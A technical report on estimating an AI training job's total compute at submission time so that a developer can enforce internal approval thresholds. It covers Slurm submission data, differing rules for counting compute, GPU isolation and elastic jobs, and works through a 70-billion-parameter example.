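# Estimating a training job's total compute before it runs, for approval thresholds

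## What does a scheduler know when a training job is submitted?

An approval threshold is the amount of computation above which an AI training job needs extra sign-off before it runs. A developer might adopt one so that no employee can start a very large training run alone. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) describes similar thresholds in law. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. A 2023 US executive order, which President Trump revoked in 2025, required companies to notify the government at 10^26. Some duties in those laws, such as evaluating the finished model, apply after training, but a developer has to apply an approval threshold before the job starts, when its total computation can only be estimated.

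This report assumes that training runs on a cluster, which is many computers, or nodes, connected by a fast network so that they can work on one problem. Nodes for AI training have accelerators, the chips that do the arithmetic, which are usually graphics processing units (GPUs). To use the nodes, employees submit a request for machines and time, called a job, to a scheduler, the software that decides which jobs run, when, and on which machines.

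A job is often only one part of a training run, the whole process that produces a model. Training programs regularly save a checkpoint, a copy of the training state from which a later job can resume, so a run that lasts months may consist of dozens of jobs. The scheduler handles each job as a separate request.

Compute is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, such as a single multiplication of two numbers with fractional parts. FLOP measures a total and is often confused with FLOP/s, which measures speed. Every accelerator has a peak rate, the most operations per second it can perform at a given numerical precision (the number of bits used for each number). Nvidia's A100 has a peak rate of 312 trillion FLOP/s (312 TFLOP/s) in a common 16-bit format, so Heim and Koessler calculate that one A100 running for a week performs 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP. This figure assumes the chip always runs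 at its peak, which never happens in real training, and Heim and Koessler call it a simplification. Clusters usually record usage in a coarser unit, the GPU-hour, which is one GPU allocated to a job for one hour, whether or not it is busy.

Suppose the approval threshold is 10^24 FLOP and a company must decide whether an employee's training job needs approval. The employee asks for 1,024 Nvidia H100 GPUs for up to 14 days, which is at most 344,064 GPU-hours. The job would train a language model with 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on 1 trillion tokens (word fragments) of text. The model is dense, meaning that every parameter is used to process every token. An H100 has a peak rate of 989 TFLOP/s in BF16, a 16-bit format, and 1,979 TFLOP/s in FP8, an 8-bit format. The team expects to achieve 40% of the BF16 peak.

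### What the submission contains

Slurm, a widely used scheduler that the company SchedMD develops, shows what there is to go on. According to SchedMD's *sbatch*, the manual page for the command that submits a job, the user hands over a batch script together with a set of options. The ones that bear on compute are these:

- the number of GPUs and, optionally, their type
- the number of nodes, which can be a range with a minimum and a maximum
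- a time limit, after which Slurm kills the job
- an account to charge
- dependencies, which hold a job back until certain other jobs have started or ended

The time limit and account are less reliable than they look. If a user leaves out the time limit, the job gets the default for its partition, the group of nodes it is sent to. Entering zero requests no limit. The account is an arbitrary string that the user can change after submission.

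The script is a weak source because it is typically a few lines that launch a program stored elsewhere on the cluster, with the path of a configuration file as an argument. Slurm receives the script but, as SchedMD notes, does not move the user's other files. The training code, the model's dimensions and the list of datasets stay on shared storage, where the scheduler does not need to open them. In the example, the figures of 70 billion parameters and 1 trillion tokens may not appear anywhere in the submission.

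An operator can check jobs at this point with a plugin, a small program that Slurm's central controller runs on every submission. According to SchedMD's *Job Submit Plugin API*, the plugin receives the values that the user explicitly set, before Slurm fills in any defaults, so it can distinguish a missing time limit from a stated one. It can log the request, change it, or reject it with a message to the user. SchedMD supplies a plugin that requires every submission to state a time limit. A companion function handles later changes to a job. An approval check would need this function too, because otherwise an employee could submit a small job and enlarge it afterwards.

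In practice, the check can only do work that finishes quickly. If the operator writes it as a Lua script, which is the simplest route, the controller runs only one copy at a time and holds internal locks that block most of its other work. SchedMD therefore advises that the script finish as quickly as possible. The script can do arithmetic on a few fields, but reading through a training codebase to work out what it will do, or waiting for a manager to reply, would take too long.

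### What the submission lacks

The scheduler lacks four facts that matter for the threshold, including the job's true duration and the speed it will achieve. The time limit only sets a maximum, and a job may finish early or crash in its first hour. The submission has no field for speed, and the user may not know it either.

The submission also doesn't include the job's purpose, except as free text. A request for 1,024 GPUs could be for training, for running a finished model on a large batch of questions, or for a simulation unrelated to AI. Slurm lets the user attach a name and a comment, but the user can write anything in either, and the name defaults to the script's name.

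Finally, the submission does not show how the job relates to earlier ones. A user can tell Slurm to start each job in a chain when the previous one ends, and this dependency hints that the jobs are related. But it only sets their order and does not show that the second job loads the first one's checkpoint. A user can also submit the second job by hand a week later, with no dependency. If the example job were the third of three similar jobs that train the same model, its submission could look the same.

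### Four factors

Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre that shares its main title and one author with Heim and Koessler's paper, write training compute as a product of four factors:

compute = accelerators × seconds × peak rate × utilization

Utilization here means model FLOP utilization (MFU), which is the rate at which the chips perform the operations the model's mathematics requires, divided by their peak rate. It falls well short of 100% because chips spend part of their time moving data through memory or waiting for earlier steps to finish. Erben and colleagues give a usual range of 20% to 60% for language models.

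Careful records are enough to apply the identity to a finished job. Before the job starts, the kind of information the scheduler has differs from factor to factor.

| Factor | Example job | Position at submission |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | 1,024 | The user declares the number, and the scheduler enforces it by allocating that many and no more |
| Seconds | at most 1,209,600 | The user declares a maximum, and the scheduler enforces it by killing the job; the true duration is unknown |
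| Peak rate | 989 TFLOP/s in BF16, 1,979 TFLOP/s in FP8 | The user may declare the type of chip, and its data sheet gives the rates; the precision is a choice inside the training code |
| Utilization | 40% of the BF16 peak, expected | Unknown: the user does not declare it and the scheduler does not enforce it |

Slurm's own limits apply to what SchedMD's *Resource Limits* calls TRES (trackable resource) minutes, which are the amount of a resource, such as GPUs, multiplied by the minutes jobs hold it. These limits account for the number of accelerators and the time, but an operator who wants to enforce a threshold in FLOP has to get the peak rate and the utilization from somewhere else.

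For the example job, multiplying the factors that the scheduler can enforce by the BF16 peak rate gives 1.225 × 10^24 FLOP, which is above the threshold. This is the job's compute ceiling, the most it could perform if every chip ran at its peak for the full 14 days. At the expected utilization of 40%, the job would perform 4.9 × 10^23 FLOP in 14 days, less than half the threshold. By a standard formula, training this particular model takes about 4.2 × 10^23 FLOP, which the job would reach in 12 days at that rate. With FP8 arithmetic, the ceiling doubles to 2.45 × 10^24 FLOP. The scheduler could therefore defensibly assign this request figures that differ by a factor of almost six, some above the threshold and some below it.

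### Two ways to be wrong

A check run before a job starts can make two kinds of error. It can hold for approval a job that would have stayed below the threshold (a needless review), or it can pass a job that then exceeds the threshold (a missed crossing).

If the operator compares the ceiling with the threshold, the example job will get a needless review, assuming its team runs it as intended. The review delays the job somewhat and takes some of the reviewers' time. That is tolerable once, but if the check stops every mid-sized job, reviewers will soon approve them without looking.

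Suppose the operator instead assumes 40% of the BF16 peak for all jobs and lets this one through at an estimated 4.9 × 10^23 FLOP. If the code in fact trains in FP8 and achieves 41% of the FP8 peak for the full 14 days, the job performs slightly more than 10^24 FLOP, and the check has missed a job that exceeds the threshold. A utilization of 41% is within the range that Erben and colleagues give, though they do not break that range down by precision. In BF16 the same job would need about 82% utilization to cross the threshold, far above anything in the range. For this request, the uncertainty about ordinary BF16 utilization matters less than the number format, which the submission does not record.

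A missed crossing is the more serious error, because the rule exists to prevent it. How many needless reviews an operator should accept to avoid missed crossings depends on how many jobs fall in the uncertain band and how much work a review takes.

Operators can use three broad methods, separately or together. A cap on GPU-hours limits the number of accelerators multiplied by the running time, and the scheduler can enforce it without information about the model. A configuration estimate calculates compute from the model's size, its architecture and the amount of training data. Metering measures compute while the job runs, so the scheduler can stop the job when it reaches a limit.

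### Who can estimate the total in advance

Heim and Koessler argue that training compute is a good basis for regulation partly because developers can estimate it before training begins. The estimate needs the architecture and the amount of data, both of which the developer settles beforehand. Developers also have strong reasons to get it right, since a state-of-the-art run can occupy tens of thousands of GPUs and cost millions of dollars, and a wrong estimate would throw off the budget. Heim and Koessler conclude that a developer with an estimate can put precautions in place for the run itself, such as stronger security against theft of the model. The same reasoning applies to an internal rule.

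OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* in August 2026 that its "largest planned frontier RL run" remained on hold while it did smaller-scale training. (RL is reinforcement learning, training by trial and reward.) To call a run the largest before it starts, a company must already have estimated its size relative to the others, at least roughly.

Erben and colleagues add a timetable for when a developer can estimate a run's compute. Three to 12 months before training, the developer has an approximate parameter count and knows the most compute it could have available, but uncertainty is very high. Experiments on smaller models make the estimate more certain 2 to 6 weeks before training. The developer has high confidence only when it commits its resources, between a few days and two weeks before the start, and complete certainty only after the run.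 The dates are approximate, because they were inferred from limited public information and from the fact that companies generally plan large expenses. Elsewhere in the same study, Erben and colleagues place sufficient certainty one to three weeks ahead. They also warn that the timetable assumes a run with a clear beginning and end. A developer that keeps updating one model indefinitely has no single moment of commitment.

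On this account, the developer's estimate is at its best at about the time the job reaches the scheduler. Erben and colleagues list what a developer would have by then: the number and type of chips, the expected utilization, the precision, the architecture, the size of the dataset, and the planned minimum and maximum durations. This list includes most of what a Slurm submission lacks. The team knows the missing information or has recorded it in planning documents and configuration files, but the standard submission fields don't include it.

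The argument is weaker for an internal threshold than for national regulation, partly because smaller jobs give teams less incentive to plan. Heim and Koessler assume a rental price of $1.80 per H100-hour, which they describe as optimistic. At that price, the example job costs about $620,000. That is a substantial sum, but far less than it would take to force a large company to forecast carefully, and a team might well submit such a job with only a rough idea of when it will stop.

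The other difficulty is that the only forecast for a run the company did not plan comes from the employee who starts it. Heim and Koessler write about companies that plan their training runs, whereas the internal rule is meant for runs that one employee starts without telling anyone. An operator can require a model configuration with every submission and have a plugin reject jobs that lack one. The plugin can then calculate the compute instantly, but it cannot determine from the submission alone whether the configuration describes the program that the script will launch.

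## Which operations count toward the threshold?

Two careful people can calculate different totals from the same honest and complete configuration because they count different operations. Suppose the team behind the example job also did some work that the submission doesn't mention. One of the company's existing 70-billion-parameter models wrote 1 trillion tokens of text, and the team kept the best tenth as training data for the new model. The team also trained an earlier version of the new model and abandoned it after 600 billion tokens. In both training runs, the code calculated the model's intermediate results twice to save memory.

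| Work | FLOP |
|---|---|
| Training the final model | 4.2 × 10^23 |
| Repeated calculations in that run | 1.4 × 10^23 |
| Writing 1 trillion tokens of text | 1.4 × 10^23 |
| The abandoned version, with its repeated calculations | 3.4 × 10^23 |

Counting only the training of the final model gives 4.2 × 10^23 FLOP. Adding the compute for the generated text brings the total to 5.6 × 10^23. Counting all operations gives 1.04 × 10^24, which is above the approval threshold.

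Three published sets of rules would produce roughly these totals. The *Issue Brief* on measuring training compute from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, gives the lowest, although it has no rule for generated text. The annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) gives 5.6 × 10^23. The guidelines do not bind companies, but the Commission will base its enforcement of the AI Act on them. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, argue for counting all the compute a project uses, which gives the highest total.

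### Operations performed and operations required

Each training step has a forward pass, in which the model makes predictions, and a backward pass, which calculates how to adjust the parameters. The backward pass needs the intermediate results of the forward pass, called activations. Storing them all takes a lot of memory, so training code often discards some and recalculates them later. NVIDIA's *Activation Recomputation*, a page of documentation for its training software, advises users to start by recomputing selected activations and to recompute all of them only if the model still does not fit in memory. A forward pass accounts for about a third of a step's operations, so full recomputation adds about a third to the total.

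MFU excludes these extra operations. If the example job ran at 40% MFU with full recomputation, its chips would run at about 53% of their peak rate.

The Commission and the Forum both exclude recomputation. The Forum reasons that the extra operations only save memory and do not make the model more capable. Casper and colleagues object that a count should cover all the compute the developer uses, including operations that the model does not need in theory, such as the many multiplications by zero that chips perform when the training code randomly switches off parts of the network. If the total serves as a proxy for capability, the Forum has the better argument on recomputation. If recomputation counted, two teams could train the same model and report totals a third apart only because one had less memory.

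The Commission and the Forum agree that every operation counts equally, whatever its numerical precision. The Forum argues that capability depends mainly on the number of operations, though it concedes that the underlying workload may differ. Under this rule, switching the example job from BF16 to FP8 leaves the required total at 4.2 × 10^23 FLOP but doubles the job's compute ceiling. Precision therefore affects estimates made from the hardware but not those made from the model's configuration.

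The Forum also permits approximations that together change the total by less than 5%, such as ignoring a few minor types of layer. For the example job, 5% is about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, which is far smaller than the differences that result from disagreements over what to include. The estimation method matters more. In a set of 23 estimates, Erben and colleagues found that hardware-based and parameter-based figures differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. Some of that gap may come from wrong guesses about utilization.

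### The disputed items

Most of the other disputes concern work that surrounds the main training run:

- Synthetic data is training material that a model has generated.
- Rollouts are a model's attempts at tasks during reinforcement learning. The training program scores them and adjusts the model to make high-scoring behavior more likely.
- A reward model is a separate model that supplies such scores.
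- In distillation, a student model learns to imitate the outputs of a teacher, which is usually larger.
- A branch is a variant of the model that the team trains and may later discard.

| Item | European Commission | Frontier Model Forum | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recomputed activations | Exclude | Exclude | Count |
| Low-precision operations | Count equally | Count equally | No rule |
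| Generating synthetic data | Count, including rejected samples, unless the data is public | No rule | Count, unless others provide the data free |
| Rollouts | Count, under the general rule | No specific rule | Count |
| Discarded branches | Exclude if they only taught people lessons | Exclude | Count |
| Training a reward model | Exclude | No specific rule | Count |
| Training a distillation teacher | Exclude | No specific rule | Count, unless others provide the teacher free |
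| Failed experiments | Exclude if they only taught people lessons | Exclude discarded versions of the model | Count if they belong to the project |
| Training a model to refuse criminal requests | Count | No specific rule | Exclude if it adds no capability |
| Original training of a downloaded open model | Count | No specific rule | Exclude |

The last two rows are exceptions to the general pattern. Casper and colleagues want the broadest count overall, but they exempt work that only reduces risks to society, so that a threshold does not discourage it. They also exempt open models and datasets that a developer gets free from others, because the compute behind them is often impossible to trace and anyone can use them anyway. The Commission counts all computation that directly contributes to parameter updates, whatever its aim, and its count for a model built on existing weights includes the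 compute that went into those weights.

The Commission's column shows how it counts compute for its 10^25 FLOP threshold. For models below that level, the Commission counts only the compute that directly contributes to parameter updates, so the same model can have two official totals.

### Synthetic data and rollouts

The AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 111*, an explanatory passage of the Act, lists synthetic data generation alongside pre-training and fine-tuning as part of a model's cumulative compute. Under the Commission's annex, for example, a team that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 must count the compute for all 100, because it needed all of them to make the selection. The annex excludes the compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data, since developers may be unable to tell it apart from other public data.

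Erben and colleagues proposed a narrower rule in their study for the Commission's research centre. They would count the compute used to generate data only if the data depends on the current state of the model in training. Compute used to generate a dataset that the team could reuse for other models would not count. In the invented example, this rule would exclude the 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP used to generate text.

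Rollouts would still count under their rule. Their case study is AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 system that learned Go entirely by playing against itself. Choosing a move by searching through possible continuations took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP, while training on that move took about 10^11 FLOP. Counting only the training would miss more than 99% of the compute.

Language models have not been that extreme, but the share is growing. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, used about 20% of its compute after pre-training.

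### Reward models and teachers

The Commission excludes the compute used to train reward models and distillation teachers. The Forum has no specific rule for either, but it says that models trained separately are separate models, which seems to exclude both.

Erben and colleagues treat such auxiliary models as a grey area. Their example is Tülu 405B, a language model from the Allen Institute for AI. Several models answered a set of prompts, another model graded the answers, and the team trained Tülu on pairs of better and worse answers. Only the last step changed Tülu's parameters. The prompts, answers and grades could have been used to train other models, so Erben and colleagues would not count most of the compute used to produce them.

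Casper and colleagues reply that rules like these let developers move compute into exempt activities. They cite DeepSeek-V3, for which DeepSeek reported direct development costs of less than $6 million. Casper and colleagues say that V3 learned heavily from R1, a more powerful model, and that the reported figure left out the cost of training R1.

The example shows that a student's own compute can be a poor guide to what the student can do. But a rule shouldn't necessarily add a teacher's full compute to every student's total, because a single large teacher could then push dozens of small students over a threshold, including students that learned little from it. A company's internal rule has less need to count teachers trained in-house, because a large one would have needed its own approval. This doesn't apply to teachers from outside the company.

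### Discarded branches and failed experiments

The Forum excludes discarded branches, reasoning that the final model does not explicitly contain information from them. Casper and colleagues point out that developers sometimes train several models with different setups and keep the best one. In that case, the rejected models did contribute, because the team needed them for the comparison.

The Commission's position here is hard to apply. It excludes compute that improves a model only through what people learn from it, such as compute used for exploratory research or failed experiments in generating data. But it counts rejected samples because the selection depended on them, and the same reasoning could apply to rejected branches. A team that discards nine out of ten batches of synthetic text could call them either rejected samples or failed experiments, and its total would be very different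 depending on which it chose.

Counting everything has problems too. Casper and colleagues accept that some basic research can't be assigned to one model, and propose that regulators require itemized, auditable reports in which developers justify their choices. Erben and colleagues worry about the burden of tracking minor activities, and would let developers skip the details for those that together make up less than 20% of the total. They also warn that merging two trained models may not combine their capabilities, even though the compute used to train each is added together.

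When an employee submits a job, nobody knows whether the team will keep the result or discard it. An approval check before the run therefore has to treat every branch as if it might become the final model.

### Compute that the usual count misses

The usual method adds up the compute for pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text, and post-training, which then refines it. Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI, says in a post written with policy writers from Google DeepMind that this worked reasonably well when the EU drafted the AI Act, because pre-training then accounted for 90% to 99% of training compute. Developers now also use a lot of compute for distillation, synthetic data and reward models, and the usual method misses much of it. Generating synthetic data for Microsoft's phi-4, for example, took about 25% as much compute as pre-training, though Epoch AI calls that model a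 relatively extreme case.

Counting more operations would not solve the whole problem, because some add far more capability than others. Epoch AI compares GPT-4o with o1-high, an OpenAI model that had extra training in reasoning and more time to think. GPT-4o scored 48% on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, and o1-high scored 77%. Epoch AI estimates that the extra training took less than 10% as much compute as GPT-4o's pre-training, although it isn't certain that o1 was built on GPT-4o. By that estimate, the extra training would add little to a total that weights all operations equally.

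Epoch AI still thinks compute is useful for deciding which models deserve scrutiny. An approval threshold only needs to support that decision, which is less demanding than predicting what a model can do.

### The thresholds in law

The EU amended other parts of the AI Act in 2026 but did not change the threshold. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, dates the amending regulation to May. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, which shows the law as of 27 July 2026, still sets the threshold at 10^25 FLOP and requires the Commission to amend it when necessary to reflect the state of the art.

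Many people want the EU to raise its threshold for "systemic" AI models. France and Germany pushed for a higher threshold to ease the burden on local companies, as Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*. The Commission had still not committed to an update in April 2026, according to Bertuzzi (2026) in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*. Erben and colleagues recommend 10^26 because the present figure captures too many older models. They acknowledge that there is also a reason to lower the threshold, because better algorithms let developers reach a given capability with less compute.

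*California SB 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations", so developers cannot avoid the threshold by switching to integer arithmetic. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. The law covers developers who have finished training such a model and those who have started training and intend to use that much compute. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, a state department must recommend whether to update the definition, considering whether developers can tell before training if the law will apply to them and whether outsiders can verify the answer.

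### How an internal threshold differs

Both laws use compute to identify models that might be dangerous. The internal rule exists to stop one employee from starting a very large run alone, so a company can reasonably count different things. If it copied the Commission's treatment of existing weights, an hour of fine-tuning on a large open model could need approval, because the job's total would include all the compute used to train that model. Counting only the compute that the employee proposes to add would make more sense. Similarly, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, companies that modify another developer's model take on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute.

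A threshold's purpose also affects its level. The example threshold of 10^24 FLOP is a tenth of the EU's and a hundredth of California's. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence. Its *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* proposes much stricter limits, requiring advance approval for training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP and making larger ones illegal. MIRI chose low figures because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model would take. A company that wants a second person to check large jobs doesn't need to know this. It can set its threshold by how many reviews its staff can do properly and how much compute it is willing to leave to one person's judgment.

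### What the scheduler can check

A job's submission does not reliably state its purpose, so training a reward model can look exactly like training a new language model. Recomputation is a setting in the training code, and the submission does not show whether a dataset is public. If the rule excluded reward models, an employee could avoid review by labeling any job as reward model training, and the scheduler could not detect the false label.

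Counting compute across the whole project is no easier to check, because the scheduler would need a record of which earlier jobs produced the data, the teacher model and the abandoned versions.

The only count an operator can check from a submission alone is everything the allocated chips could do, whatever the purpose. Erben and colleagues note that hardware-based estimates usually capture all computation however people classify it, which makes them a natural upper bound. Counting this way leads to more needless reviews, including one for the example job, whose own operations come to only 5.6 × 10^23 FLOP even with full recomputation. If the company allows exclusions, the employee has to claim them and someone has to confirm from the code and data that they apply.

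## Will the job use the accelerators it declared?

The most that the allocated chips could do depends first on how many there are. The example job declares 1,024, but four different numbers could fit that description:

- **Requested:** the GPUs that the user asks for in the submission
- **Allocated:** the GPUs that the scheduler reserves for the job
- **Visible:** the GPUs that a program inside the job can detect
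- **Busy:** the GPUs that are calculating at a given moment

An approval check should use the number of GPUs allocated to the job. On a properly configured cluster, a job can't compute on a GPU outside its allocation, so the number of busy GPUs can't exceed the number allocated.

### How a scheduler grants GPUs

A Slurm administrator lists the GPUs on each node, along with their device files, the paths Linux programs use to reach the hardware. When a job starts, Slurm reserves specific GPUs for it. According to SchedMD's *Generic Resource (GRES) Scheduling*, Slurm also sets an environment variable that lists the GPUs the job's programs should use. The user's code can overwrite this variable.

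Slurm can enforce a job's device allocation with control groups, a Linux feature that restricts what a set of processes can reach. Slurm puts the allocated device files in the job's control group, and Linux then blocks access to the others. SchedMD's *cgroup.conf* shows that this protection is off by default. SchedMD also advises sites to install a module that stops users from escaping their control group by logging in to a node directly.

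In SchedMD's support ticket *GPU Cgroup restrictions not working* (2017), an engineer found that a job saw only its allocated GPUs when isolation was on, but every GPU on the node when it was off. With isolation off, the job still seemed to use only its own GPUs, but code that doesn't keep to its allocation can use the rest. *Issue with Enforcing GPU Usage Limits in Slurm* (lyz, 2025), a post on a mailing list for Slurm users, describes a job that ran on four GPUs despite a limit of two. The limit held only after the administrator turned on isolation and upgraded Slurm. Operators should therefore test the isolation with a small job that tries to reach GPUs outside its allocation.

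Once isolation works, the number of accelerators allocated to a job is more reliable than anything in a configuration file, because the scheduler sets that number and the operating system enforces it. An employee can write "512 GPUs" in a file and launch the program on 1,024.

The number of visible accelerators is a poor substitute because it depends on which program counts them. NERSC's *Running Jobs on Perlmutter*, a guide to a supercomputer at a US national laboratory, shows a job with four GPUs and four copies of a program. Under one setting each copy detects one GPU, and under another each detects all four, so adding up their counts would give 4 or 16 for the same hardware.

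### Allocated GPUs that do no work

Many clusters allocate whole nodes. In *Characterizing Production GPU Workloads using System-wide Telemetry Data*, Cankur, Kulkarni and colleagues (2025) studied 75,703 jobs that ran on NERSC's Perlmutter supercomputer in March 2025. They found none with only one or two GPUs, because Slurm allocated all four GPUs on a node even to users who requested fewer. But NERSC's *QOSes and Charges* lists a "shared" queue that grants one or two GPUs, while jobs in the regular queue get whole nodes. NERSC charges for the nodes a job reserves, whether or not the job uses them. In the main queues of its Derecho supercomputer, NCAR, a US center for atmospheric research, likewise charges a job on a GPU node for all four of the node's GPUs.

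By default, Slurm does not pass the extra GPUs on to the programs that a job launches, but the user can specify a different number when launching them, so the check should count the extra GPUs. Counting them makes little difference for large jobs. If each node has eight GPUs, a request for 1,017 becomes 1,024, an increase of less than 1%. A request for one GPU becomes eight, but even a full node of H100s running for 14 days has a compute ceiling of only 9.6 × 10^21 FLOP, about 1% of the approval threshold. The rounding matters only if the operator adds up the compute of many small jobs.

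Spare nodes are another reason for the gap. Hardware often fails during long runs, so a team may hold a few nodes in reserve. If the example team kept 4 of its 128 nodes idle as spares, 992 GPUs would train the model and the ceiling would be about 3% too high.

The spares can instead belong to the cluster. *Using elastic training in Amazon SageMaker HyperPod*, the documentation for Amazon's model-training service, describes software that waits a set time for spare capacity after a failure, then continues with fewer machines if none becomes available. Over two weeks, a job that gets replacements this way might use more than 1,024 different GPUs without ever holding more than 1,024 at once. The operator should therefore count the GPUs the job holds at each moment, not how many different ones it has used.

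Some jobs reserve GPUs and never use them. In *Plenty of Room in the Middle*, Sheinberg, Gupta and Li (2026) monitored a university cluster of 319 GPUs for ten days in fall 2024. Jobs whose GPUs were idle throughout took up 2.82% of all reserved GPU time, and most of that idle time was in jobs that lasted more than eight hours. The 2.82% excludes idle GPUs in jobs that used some of their allocation.

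It is also hard to measure how busy the accelerators are. The standard utilization figure from Nvidia's tools counts a GPU as active whenever any program is running on it. Sheinberg and colleagues point out that an A100 can show 100% when only one of its 108 processing units is working. Slurm can record utilization for each job, but it gets the figure from the same Nvidia library. The record can show that a job never used a GPU, but it is a poor guide to how much computation a busy GPU did.

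All these gaps make the ceiling too high, so they can cause needless reviews but can't cause the check to miss a job that crosses the threshold. The check can miss such a job if the allocation changes afterward, the operator assumes the wrong type of chip, or GPUs outside the job do part of the work.

### Jobs that change size

The number of GPUs can change before a job starts. If a Slurm user requests a range of nodes, the scheduler sets the number only when it allocates them. *KEP-5440*, a design proposal for the cluster manager Kubernetes, describes a queue controller that adjusts a waiting job's GPU count based on what is available. An operator who checks only the original submission could approve a smaller job than the one that runs.

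An elastic job can also grow or shrink while it runs. AWS's *Introducing elastic training on Amazon SageMaker HyperPod* (2025) announced this feature in December 2025. The user sets a minimum and a maximum number of replicas, which are groups of machines that each train on a different share of the data. When GPUs become free, the job grows in five steps:

1. AWS's controller submits a request for the larger size to Kueue, a program that manages queues and quotas on Kubernetes clusters.
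2. Kueue admits the request if resources, priorities and quotas allow.
3. The controller starts the additional replicas.
4. The controller signals the training program, which saves a checkpoint and exits.
5. The controller restarts the program at the new size from that checkpoint.

A job can grow far beyond its starting size. One of AWS's sample configurations lets a job run on 1 to 16 nodes. The controller keeps requesting more machines until the job reaches its maximum, and if the cluster can rent extra machines automatically, these requests can make the cluster grow. The number of GPUs in the cluster today is therefore not a safe upper limit on the job's size either.

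An operator can handle elastic jobs in two ways. The simpler way is to calculate the ceiling from the largest size the job may reach. Suppose a variant of the example job starts on 512 GPUs and may grow to 1,024. Its ceiling is 6.1 × 10^23 FLOP at the starting size, below the threshold, but 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP at the maximum size. Because the larger figure exceeds the threshold, the job would need approval at submission, even if the extra GPUs never became available.

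The other way is to repeat the check before every increase. The operator then has to add what the job could already have done to what it could still do:

ceiling = ceiling so far + (new number of GPUs × remaining seconds × peak rate)

Suppose someone asks to double the variant job to 1,024 GPUs after four days. The job could have performed 1.75 × 10^23 FLOP in those four days, and could perform another 8.75 × 10^23 in the remaining ten. Each figure is below the threshold, but their sum, 1.05 × 10^24, is above it, so the increase needs approval. Checking only the new request would miss this.

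Repeating the check requires a point at which someone can refuse the additional replicas. On AWS's service, Kueue provides one, but it is optional. Without it, the controller tries to start the new replicas immediately. AWS recommends quotas that cap the total resources of each team's jobs. An operator without Kueue could use either the team's quota or the job's own maximum as the largest permitted size.

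Kueue's own support for elastic jobs is still in beta. Kueue's *Elastic Workloads* explains that a job needs a new admission to grow but not to shrink. That suits an approval check, since a smaller allocation can only lower the ceiling on the job's total compute.

However, re-admission can fail. Kueue's August 2026 release notes describe a bug that let users enlarge the groups of machines in one type of job after Kueue had admitted it, so the job would run more than its reserved quota covered. The fix prevents users from changing the size of those groups. An operator who relies on re-admission could regularly compare the number of GPUs each job holds with the number approved.

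### Why counts need a chip type

A job's compute ceiling depends on the type of GPU as well as the number. On a cluster with both A100s and H100s, a job can request 1,024 GPUs for 14 days without specifying a type. If Slurm allocates only A100s, the ceiling is 3.9 × 10^23 FLOP, which is well below the threshold. If it allocates only H100s, the ceiling is 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, which is above the threshold.

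SchedMD warns that a Slurm limit on one type of GPU does not apply to requests that don't name a type. If an administrator limits users to one Tesla GPU (an Nvidia product line) and someone requests two GPUs without naming a type, Slurm may allocate two Teslas. A company that limited only H100s would have the same problem. SchedMD says the only way to enforce such a limit is to combine it with a plugin that makes users name a type, and gives a short example.

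SchedMD's *Trackable RESources (TRES)* recommends that administrators who track a specific GPU type in usage records also track GPUs in general, because otherwise Slurm won't account for requests that don't specify a type. The general count includes every GPU, and the typed count shows which peak rate to apply.

Tracking both does not fill in a missing type. In the SchedMD support ticket *GPU accounting for AllocTRES is missing GPU subtype for some jobs* (2020), a user submitted two jobs that each requested one GPU without naming a type. Slurm recorded the first as one GPU of unstated type. The second job also requested exclusive use of the node, and Slurm recorded two V100s, an older Nvidia model. Both records included the node's name, so an operator could have looked up the missing type if all the GPUs on that node were the same, but rejecting requests without a type is easier.

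A "GPU" in these records may be only part of a chip. Administrators can split some Nvidia chips into as many as seven isolated parts, and Slurm can treat each part as a separate GPU. Giving the parts their own type name keeps them out of the count of whole chips.

Some jobs use several types of accelerator at once. Strati, Zhang and colleagues built Sailor, a research system for training across mixed hardware, because large groups of identical high-end GPUs are hard to get (*Sailor*, 2025). The user states the maximum number of each type in each location, and Sailor chooses a combination and changes it as availability changes. In one test, adding 16 V100s to 16 A100s made training 15% faster, while using 32 A100s across two locations made it 87% faster. Both setups had 32 GPUs, so anyone who saw only the total would have missed most of the difference.

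For such a job, the operator should multiply the maximum number of accelerators of each type by that type's peak rate and add the results. If Sailor could draw on up to 512 H100s and 512 A100s for 14 days, the ceiling would be 8.1 × 10^23 FLOP. Applying the H100's peak rate to all 1,024 accelerators would raise the ceiling to 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP and trigger a needless review.

### Work done outside the job

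A training program can send prompts over the network to a model that runs on other GPUs and train on the answers. In reinforcement learning, for example, a separate inference service (a system that runs finished models on request) might produce the rollouts. Device isolation does not prevent this because it only controls which GPUs on a node a job can reach.

The missing compute can be large. If the team in the example used such a service to generate its 1 trillion tokens of text, the service would perform 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP outside the training job's allocation. At 40% of the BF16 peak, that would take about 98,000 H100-hours, more than a quarter of the training job's maximum of 344,064.

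If the company's rule counts generated data, the operator needs another way to find this work. Slurm can apply a limit to all the jobs under one account, so it could count a separate inference job together with the training job if the team runs both under the same account. A service that many teams share would probably have its own account, but it could log how many tokens it generates for each training job. The operator could then convert those tokens to compute at about 1.4 × 10^11 FLOP per token for a 70-billion-parameter model.

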